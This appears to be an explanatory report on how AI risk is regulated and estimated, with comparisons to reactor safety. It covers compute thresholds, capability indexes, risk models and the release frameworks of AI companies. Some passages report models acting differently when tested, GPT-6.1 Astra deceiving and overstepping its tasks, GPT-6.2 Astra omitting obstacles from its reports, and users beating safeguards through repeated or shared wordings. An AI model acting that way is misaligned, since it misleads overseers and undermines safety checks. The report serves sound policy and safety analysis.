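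California has no equivalent of Europe's power to designate a model. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold, raise the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and remove the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

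New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature first passed it in 2025 with tests based on training cost, and later amendments introduced a $500 million revenue test like California's. Illinois has followed with a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policies. A company has to publish that evidence whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous.

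### Whether compute is ever a gate

The European, Californian and New York thresholds trigger duties for developers. A company that carried out those duties could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and sell it in Paris or Los Angeles without prior approval. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but it needs grounds other than the compute count.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to requiring a safety test before training. A draft held by the legislative database LegiPlex would have made developers decide, before they began training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. Even in that draft, compute only determined who faced the test, and what happened next depended on a separate judgment about danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most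 expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

After a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, California Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans in September 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting November recommendations include mandatory independent testing and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

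A federal export-control rule of January 2025 would have given the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a bigger role by requiring a licence to export the parameters of some unpublished models trained with more than that amount of computation. The government announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies would have had to comply. The rule would not have affected whether a company could release a model domestically.

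### What 10²⁶ operations can buy

A compute threshold does little good if dangerous models stay below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not the Kaplan of Kaplan and Garrick), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" still allows for the very strongest models to have used more.

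Anthropic had a reason to publicize the figure, which makes the company look efficient. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish also used it to argue for tighter regulation of Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects this threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, outside the scope of regulation.

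Under California's law, a company with one model above the 10²⁶ threshold still counts as a frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but the law requires a report at deployment only for frontier models. Neither requirement would apply to a company that kept every model below the threshold. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in any one training run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data.

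The main reason is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They modelled a model's capability C as

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's models, since models within a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

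e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The values of k differed widely across the three families, so the plausible range for the yearly factor is 1 (no improvement) to 50. The table shows how much compute would be needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Reaches Europe's 10²⁵ line after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Never |
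| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the central rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in two years with less than a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because many new techniques help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A sixfold gain at 10²⁶ operations may be much smaller at 10²³.

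Whether the threshold should fall as efficiency improves depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch models with a fixed level of dangerous ability, such as enough skill to break into a power company's network, the threshold should fall about sixfold a year. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, it may need to rise as developers buy more chips. In 2025 Orrick warned that California's law could cover more models over time as they cross its threshold. That may still happen, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the law misses capable models.

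### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in November 2026 that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses everything a model later learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

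| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Developers could also easily make the loss look worse by changing how they finish pretraining, without weakening the product their customers use.

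Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misbehaviour score was 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

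He proposes tracking several measures together instead. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies to test models before release. Of these, only the index is a ready-made replacement for compute as a single legal threshold.

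### A capability index as a legal line

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, and its method comes from Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, even though no model has taken all of them. The underlying formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the estimates predicted most scores well.

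Unlike pretraining loss, an index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. Kaplan argues that an index is also harder to manipulate, because a developer who wants a lower score must either weaken the product or lie about it. A weaker product loses sales, but Ho and colleagues note that scores also depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing it may use to answer. A developer could therefore choose a test set-up that lowers the score and report the result truthfully.

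The index also measures general ability, which is only loosely related to danger. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Two models with the same index score could therefore differ a lot in their ability to break into computer networks, just as two reactors with the same CDF can have very different accidents.

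Small errors would matter too. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier. If a legal threshold fell within that range, the choice of benchmarks could decide which companies had to comply. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight, even if the questions stayed the same.

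A legislature would also have to decide who controls the scale. Epoch AI has already changed its calculation to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). That is good research practice, but such a change could move a company across a legal threshold even if its model stayed the same. Google DeepMind, which would be subject to such a law, funded the original study and employed two of its authors. Lawmakers could freeze one version of the index, but models soon get nearly full marks on old benchmarks. The evaluation group METR already reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

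An index would work better as a second trigger, for models that the compute threshold misses. The EU's AI Act already allows something similar, since the Commission can consider benchmark results when deciding whether to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk.

### The case for keeping compute

Compute has practical advantages that no index has. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists, whereas benchmark scores come only after training. Checking the amount of compute used takes some records and a little arithmetic. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

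The check is easy only for someone who can see the records. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish says that outsiders had commonly overestimated Anthropic's. Still, two people with the same records should get similar answers, whereas the owner and the regulator in the invented flood example looked at the same sandbags and reached figures that differed by a factor of 20.

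Nobody can measure core damage frequency (CDF) well, but it refers to the accident that regulators want to prevent. Training compute, which developers can measure well, refers to the effort that went into a model. Counting it more carefully won't reveal how dangerous the model is, and the relationship between compute and danger changes every year as algorithms improve.

A reactor with only Green findings still gets the NRC's baseline inspections, which may catch what the risk estimate missed. California's law has no similar baseline for a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic recommends, would cover more developers, but if efficiency improves sixfold each year, about 15 months of progress would offset the change.

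## Attempts to calculate a risk figure for AI systems

Several groups have tried to go beyond training compute and estimate how much harm an AI system could do, mostly by borrowing methods from reactor safety. So far they have produced a workbook for assessing a whole AI system and detailed models of a few kinds of cyberattack.

### A risk assessment in a workbook

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PRA into a spreadsheet that developers, outside evaluators or regulators can fill in. The assessor starts with test results, a description of the system and its safeguards, and theoretical models of how the system might behave.

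A reactor analyst would then list initiating events. The workbook instead lists features of the AI system under four headings: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (such as access to the internet) and the parts of society or nature it could damage. For each feature, the assessor goes through five steps:

1. Imagine the feature at its highest plausible level, leave the others unchanged, and look for new ways to cause harm.
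2. Write out a scenario from the feature to the harm. The system may do something dangerous well, or something necessary badly.
3. Rate the severity from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic).
4. Rate the likelihood over a chosen period on a nine-level scale. The top level starts at about 1 in 10, and the bottom one is below 1 in a trillion.
5. Write down the evidence, the assumptions and the doubts.

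To estimate a likelihood, the assessor splits the scenario into stages, as in an event tree. With invented numbers, a simple misuse scenario might look like this:

chance of harm = (chance the capability exists) × (chance someone misuses it, if it exists) × (chance the misuse causes harm)

= 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006

If each of the three numbers were three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low. For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands instead of exact probabilities, but an error that large could still put the scenario in the wrong band.

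A fixed table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The workbook then produces a report card with the risk level for each group of features and the highest level overall, a grid counting the scenarios for each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single figure for the whole system "loses critical information", and want decision-makers to consider the results alongside other evidence.

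The highest level on the report card also means something different from CDF. CDF is a sum, so every extra accident sequence raises it. A system with ten scenarios at level 5 gets the same highest level as a system with one, although the first is more dangerous. The highest level can therefore understate risk. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the workbook uses the highest estimate, which can overstate risk. The final level doesn't show which of these choices had more effect.

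The 2025 workbook was an early version undergoing its first user tests. Its developers left it to later studies to test whether different teams would reach similar levels for the same system.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Much more detailed numbers came in December 2025 from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a major state. They describe the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each kind of attack, they estimate the expected damage per year:

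damage = attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The first two terms correspond to the initiating-event rate in a reactor PRA, and the third is the share of attempts that get through every protection. Murray and colleagues estimate all four for a world without useful AI, then for attackers with AI systems of different abilities.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. In this model, a criminal group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the victim's files, encrypts the originals and demands money. The table gives some of the estimates for a world without useful AI.

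| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining greater access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |

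Five more steps, ending with the encryption, each have a most likely value of 80 to 90 percent. Multiplying the most likely values for all nine steps gives a success rate of about 6 percent, so 10 groups making 200 attempts each would succeed about 130 times a year. The result ranges from one success every 12 years, with every factor at its low value, to about 8,500 a year, or 100,000 times as many, with every factor at its high value.

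Those extremes are very unlikely, because every factor would have to be near its limit at once. Murray and colleagues therefore use a computer to draw many random combinations of values, and they report the distribution of the results. Its mean can differ from the product of the most likely values, because many of the ranges are lopsided.

Murray and colleagues reach the figure of 10 groups through a chain of assumptions. They suppose that ransomware operators have 700 partners who carry out attacks, partly because one gang, LockBit, had about 190. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of around ten people, that 40 percent of the groups go after businesses of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29 percent of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year,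 and they chose 200. The two higher figures assume a success rate of about 10 percent, so the estimates of attempts and of success are not independent.

### Nine experts and five imaginary ones

Nobody has data on how much a given AI system increases any of these factors. Murray and colleagues therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. The experts saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks and estimated how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve each task. Each expert made about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their answers.

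The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Some also seemed to be poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the others and the width of their range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure.

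Repeating this for all nine attacks would have taken too long, so for the other eight Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. One cybersecurity expert checked all its estimates for plausibility, but they could be compared with human estimates only for ransomware against small businesses. In that case, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied through the risk model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

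With the AI systems available in late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the imaginary experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the starting estimates. Such ranges lower the mean, as narrow error bands did for reactors.

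Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help rank risks. The two falls in risk are a reason to be careful even with rankings. The models also leave out improvements in defence and entirely new kinds of attack, and they assume attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards.

### What reactor analysts have and AI analysts lack

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials to discuss risk limits. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on the meeting but doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's official views. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", it compares AI with aviation, where the US regulator can require that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants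 thought it would be hard to set such limits for frontier AI, because the systems are new, keep changing, have a short record of incidents and can do almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss numerical limits.

That reply is fair but incomplete. Norman Rasmussen's team began its study when large commercial reactors had hardly any operating history, but it had four things that AI analysts still lack.

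Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model does not divide into parts like these. It has billions of parameters, and none of them has a failure rate. Some components around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, can have a failure rate, but the filter's rate depends on what people ask.

A reactor may run for 40 years with the same vessel and pumps, and its owner can update the PRA when the design changes. An AI developer may replace a model within months. It can also give the same model new tools or train it further, and old test results may no longer apply. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

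Reactor analysts know what to look for, because core damage requires the fuel to overheat, which can happen in only so many ways. Even so, they have missed serious hazards, including the tsunami at Fukushima. But people use general-purpose AI systems for tasks the developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways such a system could cause harm, so their workbook covers a sample of them.

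Thousands of accident sequences in a reactor lead to the same end state, core damage, so an analyst can add up their frequencies. A stolen bank balance, an epidemic and an AI system that escapes human control share no such end state. Murray and colleagues measure everything in dollars. This works reasonably well for ransomware, but for an epidemic it means putting a price on lives, and the total would depend heavily on that price.

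AI models are easier to test than reactors in one respect, because a developer can send a model a million dangerous requests, whereas nobody can run a reactor through a million accidents to see what happens.

### How much testing can prove

Software engineers studied the limits of such testing long before chatbots. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two computer scientists in London, published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much confidence a flawless record should give. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, as in Raju's test of reactor figures, then after t₀ hours without a failure

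chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running another year without failing. For a 99.9 percent chance, it would need to have run for 999 years without failing. An analyst could start with a more favourable assumption, but most of the confidence would then come from that assumption rather than the tests.

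Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the 3/N rule, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to track how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs and project the trend forward, but Butler and Finelli found that this also needs impractically long tests. The other is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, they will rarely fail together. But tests can't confirm that failures are independent at such low rates, and in experiments,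 separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

Many AI safeguards don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls. By the 3/N rule, showing that a safeguard fails less than 1 time in 100,000 takes 300,000 attempts without a failure, and a developer can automate those attempts. Whether that failure rate is low enough depends on how many requests the system handles. With a billion requests a day, even a failure rate of 1 in a billion would mean about one failure a day.

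This kind of calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Fable 5.2 may have done. Users can also look for requests that the testers never tried.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose a safeguard is supposed to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times will succeed at least once with probability

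1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

Unlike an earthquake at a nuclear plant, a user can keep trying until a safeguard fails. A safeguard that works 99.9 percent of the time gives a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once. To hold that chance to 1 percent, the safeguard could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

In practice the attempts may not be independent. The next table compares two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000 on average. The first fails at random, while the second always fails for one wording in 1,000 and never for the others.

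| What the user does | Safeguard fails at random | Safeguard always fails for 1 wording in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one randomly chosen wording 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| Tries 1,000 randomly chosen wordings once each | 63% | 63% |
| Copies a wording that worked for someone else, and tries it once | 0.1% | 100% |

A developer who tested each safeguard with random wordings would report the same failure rate for both. But once somebody posts the successful wording online, anyone who reads it can get past the second safeguard until the developer fixes it. A user who learns from each refusal may also have a better than 63 percent chance of success, because later attempts are more likely to work.

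The average is also misleading because the most dangerous users may try hardest. Suppose that the safeguard fails at random and that 1,000 users ask for the weapon. Of these, 990 are curious and try once, while the other 10 mean to build it and try 1,000 times each.

| Users | Number | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected number who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 990 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
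| Dangerous | 10 | 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 11 on average | 0.73% on average | 7.3 |

The true number of dangerous successes is 6.3, almost 90 times the 0.07 that an analyst might calculate from the averages alone, by multiplying the 1 percent of users who are dangerous by the 0.73 percent who succeed. This is the same covariance error as in the storm example, except that here the correlation comes from people's choices.

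A developer can respond by limiting attempts. If it suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of success falls to 2 percent per account. But someone who opens 50 accounts is back at 63 percent, and anyone who can run the model on their own computer faces no limit. A more useful figure than the failure rate per attempt would be the chance that a determined person succeeds with a stated amount of time, money and skill. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a similar term to their models, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, but they left it out because safeguards were still easy to get around.

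### Risk thresholds as one consideration

Even a rough estimate can affect a decision if someone has said in advance how much risk is too much. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using both. Under their proposal, a company decides how much risk is acceptable, works out what level of ability would push risk above that limit, and then relies mainly on tests of ability. They prefer risk thresholds in principle because risk is what people care about, but ability is much easier to measure.

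A risk threshold has some practical advantages. A company that sets one before it sees the results will find it harder to argue that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so that it doesn't spend heavily on the smaller danger. And a regulator can set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to stay below it.

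However, the estimates are unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. One might estimate how much the model helps someone acquire a biological agent, and another how much it helps them release the agent. This makes it harder to aim for a particular total, but an assessor who sees only one step may not account for what happened in the earlier ones.

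They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The company would also consider the model's benefits, expert opinion and whether it had several independent safeguards.

It is also unclear where to put the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A limit's effect also depends on what it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company sets a limit for each scenario, it can meet every limit while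 the total risk keeps growing.

A further difficulty is what to compare a new model with. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' existing models, a dangerous model may seem to add very little. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

SaferAI's researchers have since argued for giving risk estimates a larger role. Murray and colleagues object that a company that tests only for capabilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as an input to a risk model, not its result. It describes one possible process in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying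 an AI system for deployment. This comes closer to making a risk estimate a condition of approval than anything Koessler and colleagues recommend.

But Touzet and colleagues want to combine probabilities for AI with what they call deterministic guarantees, which apply to outcomes that nobody should accept. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine the two. The dose limit for new American reactors is similar to such a guarantee, because applicants must meet it however unlikely core damage is.

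A regulator can prohibit a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but the developer can't prove that it never will. Some narrow guarantees are possible today, such as that a model on a computer with no network connection can't send an email. Touzet and colleagues accept that the models themselves are too opaque for broader guarantees, and they call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Until that research succeeds, much of the combined approach will depend on probabilities, its weaker part.

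### Why publish a poor estimate

People who make these estimates know how weak they are. Their main defense is that companies already judge the risk whenever they release a model, usually without saying what risk they have accepted. Writing down an estimate, even a poor one, lets other people check it.

In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues assumed that 40 percent of the relevant groups both steal and encrypt files, although they also cite sources that found data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases. A critic who thinks that nearly all groups now do both can replace 40 percent with 90 percent, which raises the number of groups from about 10 to about 20. The critic and the modellers then know which assumption they disagree about and can look for better data on it, which they could not do if Murray and colleagues had only called the risk "moderate".

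This argument supports publishing the whole calculation, not just the total. Participants at the Paris meeting warned that numbers can hide how much a limit depends on value judgments, and a total without its workings also hides the factual assumptions. Such a total can also persuade people who would have questioned a plain opinion, as the Davis-Besse estimate persuaded some NRC officials. Still, outside experts could later find the mistakes in that estimate, whereas they could not review the unrecorded meeting at which the NRC agreed to the delay.

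## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, and each has published a safety framework that explains how. None of the frameworks sets a numerical limit on risk like the NRC's 1 in 10,000. The companies describe dangerous abilities in words, test whether a model has them, and then judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

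### Thresholds described in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and it also requires such safeguards during development if the model reaches Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Legal compute thresholds are not part of this process, and OpenAI covers them in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.

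Anthropic lists eight versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the policy has also required the company to publish Risk Reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's staff write these reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

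The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. Staff run early-warning tests with thresholds set so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, an internal governance body has to accept a written safety case before general release.

Crossing any of these thresholds obliges the company to strengthen its safeguards or explain them. The release then depends on whether the company's own people find the result convincing.

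### A factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closest to being numerical. A model crosses it if AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was referring to progress in the capabilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers, which might double without doubling the rate of progress.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a fuller, private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

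METR then made its own estimate from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results for the period since October 2025, compared with the previous 19 months. The last row adds a calculation, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, based on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

| Measure of progress | Multiple of the earlier rate |
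|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, best estimate | 1.9 |
| The same, 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Only the part of the 1.9 that METR attributes to AI | About 1.7 |

If release depended on the threshold, the choice of row could determine whether Anthropic passed. The baseline also differs from the policy's baseline, which ends in 2024.

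METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A model can therefore cross the threshold without being very dangerous, which is a good reason not to make release depend on whether a model has crossed it.

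Anthropic had already found a sensible way to handle doubtful cases. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so it mattered less whether the model had crossed the threshold.

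### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

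OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company decided whether Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded from all these results, rather than from any particular score, that Astra met the threshold.

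OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September because it judged the safeguards sufficient. It had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen them, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help,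 and overstepping a task does the most damage when no human is involved.

Jain explained the "bar" in terms of kinds of behaviour rather than a pass mark, so somebody had to decide how much deception was too much. The capability thresholds did not settle this either, because they describe what a model can do, not what it tends to do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and would revise its framework. OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest capability threshold, then withheld the next model for a reason outside those thresholds.

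OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced these omissions with extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent. The results were mixed, so somebody had to weigh them. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults in the model it shelved.

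### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new weapons

Anthropic has a lower biology threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for help with new kinds. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

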